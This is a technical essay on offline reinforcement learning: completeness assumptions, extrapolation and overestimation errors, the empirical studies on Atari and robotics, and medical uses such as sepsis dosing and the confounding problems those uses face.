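Philip Amortila, Nan Jiang and Tengyang Xie reduced the problem to two states. State 1 has the feature 0.9 and leads to state 2 without a reward. State 2 has the feature 1 and leads back to itself, with the same unknown reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, the value of state 1 is always 0.9 times that of state 2, so a single weight θ can represent both values exactly, whatever the reward is. But if the data contain only transitions from state 1, every record gives the equation 0.9θ = 0.9θ, which holds for any θ, so even infinitely many records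 cannot determine θ.

The plant in the previous section seemed to avoid this problem. Its records at low wear limited the error at high wear because the error was a straight line. With a linear class, completeness makes the relevant errors linear. Without completeness, data in every feature direction guarantee very little.

The log in this two-state problem leaves out a state, but learning can fail even when coverage is good. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that a good concentrability coefficient and realizability together are not enough, as Chen and Jiang had conjectured. Even if the class contains the Q-function of every policy, the data needed grow with the number of states. Foster and colleagues call the obstacle "over-coverage". A batch can include states that policies rarely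 or never reach, and these extra records can hide differences the learner needs to detect. An online learner would not meet those states in such proportions, and the gap between online and offline learning can be arbitrarily large even with a handful of features.

The theorem shows that a learner needs something beyond coverage and realizability, but not that this must be completeness. Several groups have since tried alternatives.

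### Keeping whole trajectories

Most of the theory treats a batch as a set of separate transitions, but a real log usually also records which step followed which. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) show that knowing this order can replace the completeness assumption for linear function classes.

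In their example, completeness fails at a state where the choice does not matter. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives 0.5 now and 0.5 a step later. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so a single feature with the same value for both represents the Q-function perfectly. But the Bellman update of a function that is zero at the next step is just the immediate reward, which is 1 for one action and 0.5 for the other. The feature cannot represent this update because it has the same value for both actions.

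The remedy is to skip states where all actions are worth nearly the same. When a recorded trajectory passes through one, the target keeps adding up the recorded rewards and uses an estimated value only at the first state where the choice of action matters. With the right states skipped, the linear class is complete. The method needs the whole trajectory because a single transition doesn't include the rewards that follow a skipped state.

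The learner does not know which states to skip. To find a good policy, it considers many possible skipping rules, builds a Q-function for each rule that passes a test, and chooses the Q-function with the highest value at the start. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to do this.

The method requires a linear class that contains the Q-function of every policy that depends only on the current state. The batch must also cover everything those policies could reach, and to estimate one policy's value the learner must know the behaviour policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, finding a policy within ε of the best takes

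C³ · H⁷ · d³ / ε²

trajectories, where C is the concentrability coefficient, H the number of steps and d the number of features. With all three equal to 10 and ε = 1, where the highest possible return is 10, that is ten trillion. The result shows that the data requirement is polynomial. It is not a recipe.

Trajectories do not help with weaker assumptions about the class. The following table assumes good coverage and whole trajectories throughout, and "no" means that the data needed grow with the number of states or exponentially with the number of steps:

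| Q-functions the class contains | Enough to evaluate a policy? | Enough to find a good policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one in question (of the evaluated or the optimal policy) | no | no |
| Those of all policies, in a linear class with known features | yes | yes |
| Those of all policies, in an arbitrary class | no | no |

The two entries in the top row come from separate papers of 2024 and 2026, so this part of the map is recent.

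### Weighting the records by the policy's visits

Weighting the records by the policy's visits made the two-state example converge. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* turns this weighting into a general method for fitted Q-evaluation, which changes only the weights of the records and keeps the same targets and regression.

To see why it works, let d be the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy π visits when each later step counts β times as much as the one before. By definition, d equals 1 − β times the starting distribution, plus β times d moved one step forward. So d moved one step forward is nowhere larger than d/β. If the squared gap between two Q-functions averages D under d, it averages at most D/β one step later. The Bellman update multiplies the gap by γ, so the new average is at most γ²D/β. A regression that uses d as its weights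 cannot increase this. A whole round therefore multiplies the root-mean-square gap by at most

γ / √β

which is below 1 if β is larger than γ². Choosing β = γ gives √γ, or 0.949 with γ = 0.9. The two-state example, at 0.924, is within that bound.

The proof requires a convex function class, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in it. Linear classes are convex, but those of ordinary neural networks are not. If the class contains the true Q-function of π, the iteration converges to it. If it does not, the result with γ = 0.9 can be up to 19.5 times as far from the true Q-function as the best function in the class.

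The batch still has to cover everything π visits, and the weights, which are the ratios of π's visits to the batch's records, have to be estimated because they are not observed. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate them with a fitted iteration. This works because the weights satisfy a balance equation similar to Bellman's, in which visits to a pair come either from the start or from the pairs before it. The update and the fit both shrink the same measure of distance between distributions, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which avoids the mismatch that affects fitted Q-evaluation. The class of candidate weights has to contain the true ones, but it does not have to be complete. When the batch does not cover everything π visits, a variant counts π's visits only up to the first uncovered pair, which gives a cautiously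 low estimate of the return if no reward is negative.

An assumption about the function class is therefore still needed in addition to realizability, but it is a simpler one. The learner must be able to represent the visit ratios as well as the values.

In experiments with exact weights on an adaptation of Baird's example, the weighted iteration stayed stable as the batch became less like the data π would collect, while the ordinary iteration slowed down or diverged. The gain with estimated weights was smaller. Across 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each from a cart-pole simulation, weighting reduced the average error in the estimated value from 6.0 to 5.1 and helped in 44 of the 50.

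Finding the best policy is harder, because the right weights depend on a policy that the learner does not have yet. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, replace the maximum in the target with a smoothed one. A *temperature* controls the smoothing, and at high temperatures the policy stays close to a fixed reference policy. Near the solution, the smoothed update behaves like the evaluation of a single policy, so weighting by that policy's visits restores convergence. The region where this holds shrinks as the temperature falls. The method therefore starts at a high temperature, where it converges from any starting point, then lowers the temperature gradually and recomputes the weights at each step. The function class must contain the solution at the final temperature.

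On a six-state test problem, the unweighted iteration multiplied one component of the error by −1.19 in every round and ended up alternating between two functions. With 20,000 transitions, it never came near the solution, while the weighted version always did. On the cart-pole task, combining weighting with cooling did better than cooling alone on 29 of 30 datasets.

Those results on the cart used the fifth root of the estimated weights, which pulls extreme weights towards 1. The unmodified weights reduced the return by about 16 points, while the fifth root raised it by about 5 and the square root by about 7. Exact weights would justify the full correction in the theory, but estimated weights are noisy, and a few very large ones make the regression effectively depend on only a few records. Estimating the weights once, at the final temperature, and skipping the cooling also made the policies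 slightly worse.

### Correcting a finished estimate

Calibration corrects a value estimate after training. Van der Laan and Kallus proposed *Bellman calibration* in 2025 for estimating the value of a given policy. It takes any value estimate and sorts the states into bins by their estimated value. Each bin's new value is the average Bellman target of its records, and the averaging repeats with the new values. Because the bins stay fixed, each round averages with the same weights, so the iteration converges without assuming completeness or realizability.

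Calibration cannot separate states in the same bin. If two machines both have an estimated value of 5 but true values of 4 and 6, the calibrated estimate for both is still 5, which is correct on average but off by 1 for each machine.

Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, instead fits a model of the original estimate's error, sorts the states into bins by their predicted error, and adds one correction per bin. The two machines then end up in different bins if the model predicts sufficiently different errors for them. In his tests on a synthetic problem, a customer relationship simulator and three control tasks, this method always improved on the original estimate, including where plain calibration had made it worse.

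The method needs a small extra sample collected by running the evaluated policy, which a strict batch learner does not have. The large log must also give every action the policy takes a reasonable probability. If the error model is trained on complete episodes, the error that calibration cannot remove is at most the error of that model. But if it is trained on single transitions, as in Morimura's experiments, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink as the model improves. This term is the inherent Bellman error of the functions that depend only on the predicted error, multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)².

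## What goes wrong when the batch lacks the actions the learned policy prefers?

A regression gives a value for any state and action, including actions that nobody in the log took. If one of those values is too high, the greedy policy chooses that action, and the Bellman update carries the error into the values of other states. This is usually called *extrapolation error*. Coverage conditions rule it out, but real logs rarely meet them.

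### The corridor with one record missing

In the three-cell corridor, leaving on the left earns 50, leaving on the right earns 100, and γ is 0.75. Remove one of the six records, the move left from cell 2. That move is worth 42.19, but suppose the regression assigns it 200 in every round. The other five values still come from records:

| Cell, action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later | Correct value |
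|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, right | 0 | 150 | 150 | 56.25 |
| 2, left (no record) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 42.19 |
| 2, right | 0 | 75 | 112.50 | 75 |
| 3, left | 0 | 150 | 150 | 56.25 |
| 3, right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Moving right from cell 1 and moving left from cell 3 both lead to cell 2, so the estimated values of both moves rise to 0.75 × 200 = 150. The greedy policy now goes right in cell 1 and left in cells 2 and 3. Wherever the walker starts, it ends up going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and earns nothing. Starting from cell 1, the best policy earns 56.25, and stepping out on the left earns 50.

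More rounds don't correct the false 200, because each regression has targets only for the five recorded moves. From round 3 on, the training error is zero. Adding more copies of the same five records would change nothing. Adding a single record of the missing move would make the greedy policy correct again after three rounds, because that record's target depends on cell 1 and not on the false 200.

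Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved a general version of this for tabular Q-learning. On a fixed batch, it finds the optimal values of a different problem, in which every missing state-action pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Here, the learned policy is the best one for a corridor with a door in cell 2 that ends the episode with a reward of 200.

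Any guess above 75, not just one as extreme as 200, makes the walker turn left in cell 2. If all values were capped at 100, the largest reward, the walker would still go back and forth between cells 1 and 2, although it would leave correctly from cell 3.

A fixed guess is also a mild case, because with most regression methods the guess depends on the other fitted values, which it has raised. Suppose the regression always values the missing move at 1.4 times the value of moving left from cell 3. Each round then multiplies the value of moving left by 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05, so from round 3 on it grows by 5% per round without limit. Riedmiller's artificial goal examples stopped a similar drift in neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ).

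### Maximising over noisy values

Values can also be too high when the batch contains every action, because the target takes a maximum over actions. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this systematic overestimation as a prime source of failures when Q-learning uses function approximation.

Suppose a state has n actions that are all equally good, and each fitted value has an independent error, spread evenly between −ε and ε. The errors average zero, but the learner takes the largest value. The largest of n numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. Stretching the range to run from −ε to ε gives an average largest error of

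2ε · n/(n + 1) − ε = ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The update multiplies this by γ, so on average the target is too high by

γε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With γ = 0.99 and errors of at most ε = 1, the bias is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 joystick actions of an Atari game. If it recurs in every state and every round, it builds up to about 33 and 89. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2ε, the maximum always picks that one, and the bias disappears.

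An overestimate that was the same everywhere would not change the policy. In practice, states with more actions or noisier values are overestimated more, so the policy favours actions that lead to them.

As the batch grows, ε and the bias shrink for recorded actions but not for absent ones, because the batch has no data to limit their error. The maximum also makes extrapolation error worse, because the learner uses guesses that are too high and ignores those that are too low, even though both are equally likely. With continuous actions, the learner maximizes over infinitely many candidates, so the maximum can fall on the most overrated action in the whole range.

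### Records in the wrong proportions

A third problem can arise even if the batch contains every action and the maximum is not involved. The regression gives more weight to errors in states that occur more often in the batch, but the learned policy may visit states in quite different proportions.

Suppose a regression tree puts the moves right from cells 2 and 3 into one leaf, so that both must have the same value. With equal numbers of records from each cell, that value settles at 80. If 95% of the records come from cell 3, it settles at 98.7, which is nearly right for cell 3 but far above the correct value of 75 for cell 2. Moving right from cell 1 is then valued at 74, compared with 60 when the records are equal and a correct value of 56.25. A walker who starts in cell 1 passes through cells 2 and 3 once each, so equal numbers of records would have suited it better.

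Reweighting the records would restore the even mixture but cannot help with state-action pairs that the batch lacks. A larger tree would remove the need for reweighting.

The three problems respond differently to more data from the same source:

| Problem | Possible with every action in the batch? | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent actions | no | no |
| Maximising over noisy values | yes | yes, the noise shrinks |
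| Records in the wrong proportions | yes | only if the function class is flexible enough |

### Worse than the agent that made the data

DQN and its relatives learn from stored transitions that earlier versions of the policy collected, so people had assumed that they could learn from anyone's data. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with DDPG, the descendant of NFQ for continuous actions. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They gave a new DDPG learner, which never acted in the simulator while learning, three kinds of batch:

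- everything that another DDPG agent had stored over a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions so that the data would be varied
- the same data stream as another DDPG agent, at the same time as that agent was learning from it
- a million transitions from a fully trained agent

In all three cases the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second result is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records. Yet the agent that chose the actions did better in every trial, and its value estimates were stable while the other learner's diverged.

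Data from a fully trained expert did not help either. The learner overrated actions that the expert never took and soon chose them, and its value estimates diverged quickly. In the corridor, an expert's log would contain only moves to the right, so the learner would have to estimate the value of every move to the left without data.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, described how the mistakes spread. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error of the Q-function after round k, and δₖ(s, a) the new error that the regression makes in that round. Then

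ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

Training reduces δ only at recorded pairs, but the maximum runs over all actions, so an error at a single unrecorded action can enter the values of well-recorded pairs. In the corridor, the error at the missing move is about 158, so by the formula, the error for moving right from cell 1 can be as large as 118. It is actually 94, even though that move is in the batch. Kumar and colleagues call this *bootstrapping error*, after *bootstrapping*, which means computing targets from one's own estimates.

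They trained soft actor-critic, another algorithm for continuous actions, on expert data from a simulated running robot. The returns were negative, but the estimated values were positive and very large. Larger samples did not fix this discrepancy, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

They then compared batches of a million transitions each, collected by a random policy, a half-trained one and a nearly optimal one. A standard algorithm often did well on the random data and failed on the nearly optimal data. Random data contain every action with equal probability, so the learner rarely has to extrapolate. The early experiments also used random batches, so they rarely required extrapolation either.

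### Learning by watching

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two learners on one data stream, but their experiment did not show which part of the algorithm was at fault. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) investigated this question. The setup resembles a 1963 experiment in which two young animals saw the same things but only one controlled their movement, and only that one learned to see properly.

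Their "tandem" consists of an active and a passive learner with separately initialized networks. The active learner plays the games and fills the buffer, and both train on the same transitions in the same order. Both use Double DQN, which chooses the best next action with one network and takes its value from an older copy to reduce the bias from maximising. Across 57 Atari games, the passive learner generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active learner usually chose, but different values to the others. After 100 million steps, their greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

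To find out how much of the failure came from bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive learner on the active learner's targets. The passive learner no longer overestimated relative to the active learner, but it performed only a little better and still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

This can happen in the corridor. Suppose the learner gets the correct targets for all five recorded moves, so that no false value spreads, but the guess of 200 stays in place. Its fitted values for those moves are then perfect, but the walker still turns left in cell 2 and right in cell 1 and earns nothing, because choosing the best action also involves comparing a good estimate with a guess.

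In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent, froze it, and had it keep playing to generate data. They then continued training a copy with the same weights on those data. The copy only had to play as well as it already did, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy learned the frozen policy's values without any maximum in the targets, and even when it did plain regression on the observed returns. The estimates were accurate for common actions and wrong for rare ones, and the greedy policy then chose some of the rare ones.

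They varied several other parts of the setup:

| Change | Effect on the passive learner |
|---|---|
| More random actions by the active learner | did better relative to the active learner |
| Random repeats of actions by the game itself | no substantial change |
| Larger buffer | fell behind more slowly, but still fell behind |
| More training updates on the same data | did worse |
| Wider networks | smaller gap |
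| Deeper networks | larger gap |
| Sharing all but the last layer with the active learner | about as good as the active learner |
| 10–20% of its data from its own play | much smaller gap |
| 50% of its data from its own play | no gap |

More randomness from the game did not help because it added no new actions to the data. If the passive learner's only problem had been too little training, more updates should have helped.

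Data from the learner's own play include the actions it overrates, so a fairly small share of such data can correct many of its mistakes. Lange and colleagues saw only weak evidence of this on their real cart.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset, but a large study of Atari logs, published two years earlier, suggests that this is too strong.

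### Logs that were good enough

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and logged all their experience, producing 300 datasets. Each agent played 200 million frames, which gave 50 million transitions because it acted on every fourth frame. The researchers then trained new agents only on these logs, for five times as many updates as the original DQN.

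The scores below are medians over the games. A score of 100% equals the fully trained DQN that had collected the data, and 0% equals random play:

| Learner | Median score | Games in which it beat the original DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, newer optimizer (Adam) | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| Random Ensemble Mixture (REM) | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of returns, and REM trains many Q-functions at once on random mixtures of them. None of these methods restricts the policy to actions in the log. The biggest improvement came from changing only the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, so part of the apparent problem with fixed data was an ordinary training problem. The learners also did more than copy the logged actions, since plain imitation performed poorly on such a mixed dataset.

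Agarwal and colleagues ran each agent in the game at regular intervals and reported its best performance, which gives their scores an advantage that a real batch learner lacks. They also found that performance got worse after a certain number of updates.

Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the first Hopper experiment on three simulated robots, again using the full record of a DDPG agent's million training steps. This time they added TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q-functions and uses the lower value in its targets, which counteracts the bias from maximising. TD3 did better than both the agent that had collected the data and a new DDPG learner, so the original failure on this kind of batch was partly a weakness of DDPG.

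### Why the results differ

The larger size of the successful logs explains at most part of their success. Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that size was the explanation, since their own buffer held only a million transitions. (They put the Atari logs at 200 million transitions, but that is the number of frames.) In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues trained one DQN for 10 million steps on each of nine Atari games, stopped its training, and let it collect 10 million new transitions. In 80% of the episodes it acted at random a fifth of the time. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly when trained on these data. QR-DQN was the best of the three and still generally did worse than the noisy policy that had produced the batch.

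Agarwal and colleagues had also trained QR-DQN and REM on random samples of their logs for five games. With 10% of the log, or about 5 million transitions, both roughly matched the fully trained DQN. In the other study, the same two algorithms had failed with twice as many transitions. Both studies used Adam for these methods, so the optimizer does not explain the difference.

| Data | Transitions | Result |
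|---|---|---|
| One fixed, half-trained DQN with added noise (Fujimoto and colleagues) | 10 million | QR-DQN and REM generally below the policy that collected the data |
| All stages of a DQN's training, 10% sample (Agarwal and colleagues) | 5 million | about equal to the fully trained DQN |
| First tenth of a DQN's training (Agarwal and colleagues) | 5 million | better than the best policy in the data on most games |
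| All stages of a DQN's training, 1% sample (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.5 million | far below the fully trained DQN |

The batch that failed came from one policy, and the ones that worked at 5 million transitions came from a long series of changing policies. A DQN's preferred actions change many times during training, so for most situations the log probably includes similar ones in which an earlier version preferred a different action, along with what that action led to. A fixed policy with some noise also tries other actions, but it tries each one rarely and then returns immediately to its usual behaviour, so its log seldom shows what happens when a different plan is followed for a while.

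This explanation also fits the Keepaway results, in which Kalyanakrishnan and Stone found that dropping the early, bad data made learning worse. It does not fit DDPG's failure on the full record of another agent's training, so a varied batch also needs a learner that can handle it. The studies used different sets of games, so the comparison between 5 and 10 million transitions is only approximate.

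Batches like those that worked may be uncommon in practice. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues generated their data with a single policy because real systems usually run one policy for a fixed period. Few organisations have a log from a controller that began by acting at random and tried a wide range of actions as it improved.

### When more data make things worse

If the behaviour policy takes an action very rarely, more data can even make the result worse for a while.

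Suppose a learner chooses between two actions. Action A always earns 0.5. Action B earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.4. Only one record in a thousand is of action B, and the learner uses a table that gives unseen actions a value of zero. It makes a mistake whenever the recorded average for B happens to exceed 0.5:

| Records in the batch | Expected records of B | Chance that the learner picks B |
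|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2% |

With 100 records, the batch usually contains no examples of B, so the learner stays with A. With 1,000, it often contains one, and a single lucky outcome makes B look like the best action. B's average outcome becomes reliable only with a much larger batch.

In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) showed that several methods found the best policy less often as the batch grew, because rare events began to appear and the methods built their targets on them. They used two small problems, with episodes of 2 and 10 steps, and ran each method 100 times at each sample size. With very large batches all the methods recovered. Some of the methods that failed had been designed to avoid unfamiliar actions, but they checked only whether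 an action was common in its state, not how rarely the state itself appeared.

The effect of adding data therefore depends on what the new data contain. Learners generally did better with more data from Agarwal and colleagues' logs, which came from many policies, but more samples of Kumar and colleagues' expert data made no difference.

### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether standard methods can solve any task when the batch is both enormous and varied. They used four simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a given goal, none of which any published offline method had solved with the original datasets. In one, a robot arm moves several cubes into place one after another. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle "Lights Out", and in the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant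 maze.

Park and colleagues generated up to a billion transitions for each task, a thousand times as many as in a typical dataset, using scripted controllers that did random things such as picking up and placing random cubes. They deliberately removed other difficulties by giving the learner exact measurements instead of camera images and leaving out goals that would have required it to go beyond the data. They also checked that standard methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts. Missing actions are therefore an unlikely explanation for failure.

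One study tested four standard methods, one of which only imitates the data, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and a billion transitions. None solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the task with the most cubes. Performance often levelled off well below a 100% success rate. Enlarging the networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was not enough, and the largest network took eight days to train.

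Park and colleagues blame the *horizon*, the number of steps between an action and its result. In fitted Q-iteration and its relatives, a reward travels back one step per update, and each step can add a little error. To isolate this effect, they built a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states where the correct action moves the learner forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The batch covered every state and action evenly, so extrapolation was not an issue.

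One experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets add up the recorded rewards of the next 64 steps before using an estimated value. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the row got longer, and larger networks and different learning rates helped little. If each update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total at the start of the longest row would be about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets.

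Multi-step targets substantially improved a standard method on many of the robot tasks, with the same network and otherwise the same training. Park and colleagues also argue that distant goals make the policy itself hard to fit. Splitting the policy into two networks, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that chooses the actions to reach it, helped on a different set of tasks. Without that split, some methods never scored above zero on the cube tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines multi-step targets with a split policy, and it was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks.

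Even so, no method reached a 100% success rate on all four tasks with a billion transitions, and in some cases SHARSA's performance did not improve steadily with more data. Splitting the task into two levels only shortens the chain of updates, so errors still accumulate along it. Park and colleagues list as open questions whether a learner can avoid such chains and whether a simple method can handle horizons of any length. Theoretical results suggest that the difficulty is avoidable, but nobody had turned them into a deep learning method that worked on these tasks.

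Multi-step targets also depend more on how well the recorded controller acted. A 64-step target includes the rewards from whatever that controller did over those 64 steps. A one-step learner can combine good decisions from different records, but a learner with long targets relies on each recorded stretch being close to the best way of getting from its start to its end.

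## What happens with records that were not collected for learning?

Medicine looks like an ideal use for batch learning because doctors make long sequences of decisions, hospitals record what they did and what happened next, and nobody can let a program try treatments at random. Researchers began applying batch learning to medicine within a year of the first paper on tree-based fitted Q-iteration, starting with simulated patients.

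### From simulated patients to slices of brain

*Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006) used fitted Q-iteration to schedule HIV drugs. Taking the drugs long-term has side effects and lets resistant strains develop, so some doctors had tried cycling patients on and off treatment, hoping that the immune system would come to control the virus without drugs. Every five days the learner prescribed either of two drugs, both or neither. The state had six measurements, including the amount of free virus and the numbers of healthy and infected cells.

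The patients were simulated with a published set of equations for the infection. Thirty of them took random drug combinations for 1,000 days, which gave 6,000 transitions. Nine more groups of thirty followed, each treated with the best policy learned so far 85% of the time and with random combinations otherwise. The batch therefore grew as learning went on, and it ended with 60,000 transitions. The final policy gave the drugs, with some breaks, for about 380 days and then stopped both permanently, and the simulated patient settled into a healthy state. Even a policy learned from ten patients had a lower cost than constant treatment or no treatment.

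Ernst and colleagues tested the policy only on the equations that had produced the data, and they listed what would be harder with real patients. Patients differ from one another and do not always take their drugs. Laboratories at the time could not distinguish some of the healthy cells counted in the state from the infected ones. Researchers could not tune the cost function or the discount factor by trial and error on patients.

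*Adaptive Treatment of Epilepsy via Batch-mode Reinforcement Learning* (Guez, Vincent and colleagues, 2008) used recordings from five slices of rat brain treated with a drug that causes seizure-like activity. Experimenters had stimulated the slices electrically at fixed rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 pulse per second, with pauses in between. Every two seconds, the learner chose one of these rates or no stimulation, based on 114 numbers computed from the last 16 seconds of the signal. The algorithm adapted its trees for 30 rounds and then kept their tests fixed.

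The researchers trained on four slices and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each slice had been the test slice. They did not run the policy, so they kept only the test records in which the actual stimulation happened to match the policy's choice, and counted how many of those showed a seizure. By this measure, the policy had about 25% fewer seizure records than steady stimulation at 1 pulse per second, and used a tenth of the pulses.

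This measure favours any policy that stimulates more during seizures, whether or not stimulation stops them. If 100 records come from a period without stimulation and 13 of them were made during seizures, a policy that stimulates only during seizures agrees with just the 87 seizure-free records, so its measured seizure rate is zero. The learned policy did stimulate more during seizures.

The same group later tested a learned controller on live tissue. In *Adaptive control of epileptiform excitability in an in vitro model*, Panuccio, Guez and colleagues trained it on about 12 hours of recordings and tried it on 11 new slices. Seizure-like activity took up about 1% of the time under the controller and 2% under steady pacing at 1 pulse per second, compared with 16% to 24% without stimulation. The controller usually needed fewer pulses than steady pacing. The trial was too small to show whether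 the controller also prevented more seizures than steady pacing did.

### Hospital records of sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors give fluids and *vasopressors* (drugs that raise blood pressure) in widely varying amounts. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a dosing policy from 17,083 intensive-care stays in Boston and tested it on records of 79,073 stays at other American hospitals.

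"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care" (2018) divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and used 48 measurements to group the blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels each for intravenous fluids and vasopressors gave 25 actions. The reward was +100 for survival, −100 for death, and zero at every step in between. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting and solved the resulting model by policy iteration. Fitted Q-iteration with a table would reach the same values from the same counts, so the study rests on the same assumptions as that method.

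On the other hospitals' records, the estimated value of the learned policy was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. These results all came from old records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice from such models, repeats an estimate that the models could cut deaths from around 13% to around 5%.

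*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already described many ways in which such a study can mislead, using sepsis records from the same Boston database. Komorowski and two of his coauthors helped write it. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) followed with a more hostile criticism.

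### Treatments that doctors rarely choose

When Gottesman's team trained a standard learner on the sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. Because the records contain almost no untreated patients in that condition, the learner made an extrapolation error, assigning a higher value to an option with little data than to one with known bad results. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes a learned policy that treated severe sepsis less aggressively.

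Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by dropping transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Replying to Jeter's team in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that doctors had chosen the advised action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often in the other 237.

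A threshold of five records removes unseen actions but leaves a lot of noise. Suppose 60% of patients survive under the usual treatment, and ten rarer treatments are equally good, with five records each. There is about a 55% chance that all five patients survive under at least one of the rarer treatments, and the learner would then prefer that treatment to the usual one. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter's team also worried that Q-learning might recommend dangerous treatments because rare ones have high but noisy values.

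### What doctors see and the record omits

Doctors also act on things that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks. If such a factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is a *hidden confounder*. Suppose a state contains two equally common kinds of patient, and the record does not distinguish them:

| Patient | Share who get the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
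|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Less ill | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The drug raises every patient's chance of survival by ten points. Giving it to all patients would save 70% of them, and giving it to none would save 60%. But 90% of the treated patients in the record are gravely ill, so their survival rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. The rate for untreated patients is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%. A learner would estimate that withholding the drug is better by 22 points. The record contains both actions for both kinds of patient, so the error does not come from poor coverage, and more data would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

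Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, discuss a published model of diabetes treatment that uses a single blood-sugar measure as its state. Kidney function also affects how the disease develops, and guidelines recommend different treatments depending on it, so leaving it out can bias what a learner concludes about the drugs.

Preparing the data can hide information that the hospital recorded. Jeter's team pointed out that within four hours a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give vasopressors and the pressure can recover. The four-hour average may look normal, so the data appear to show a doctor giving vasopressors to a patient who did not need them. The learned policy also depends on how the measurements are grouped into states. Gottesman's team sorted the same measurements into 100 groups five times,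 with different random starts, and learned a policy each time. The later policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

No test on the data can show that they contain every confounder. Gottesman's team therefore advised asking clinicians whether anything that guides their decisions is missing from the records.

### Few outcomes and changing practice

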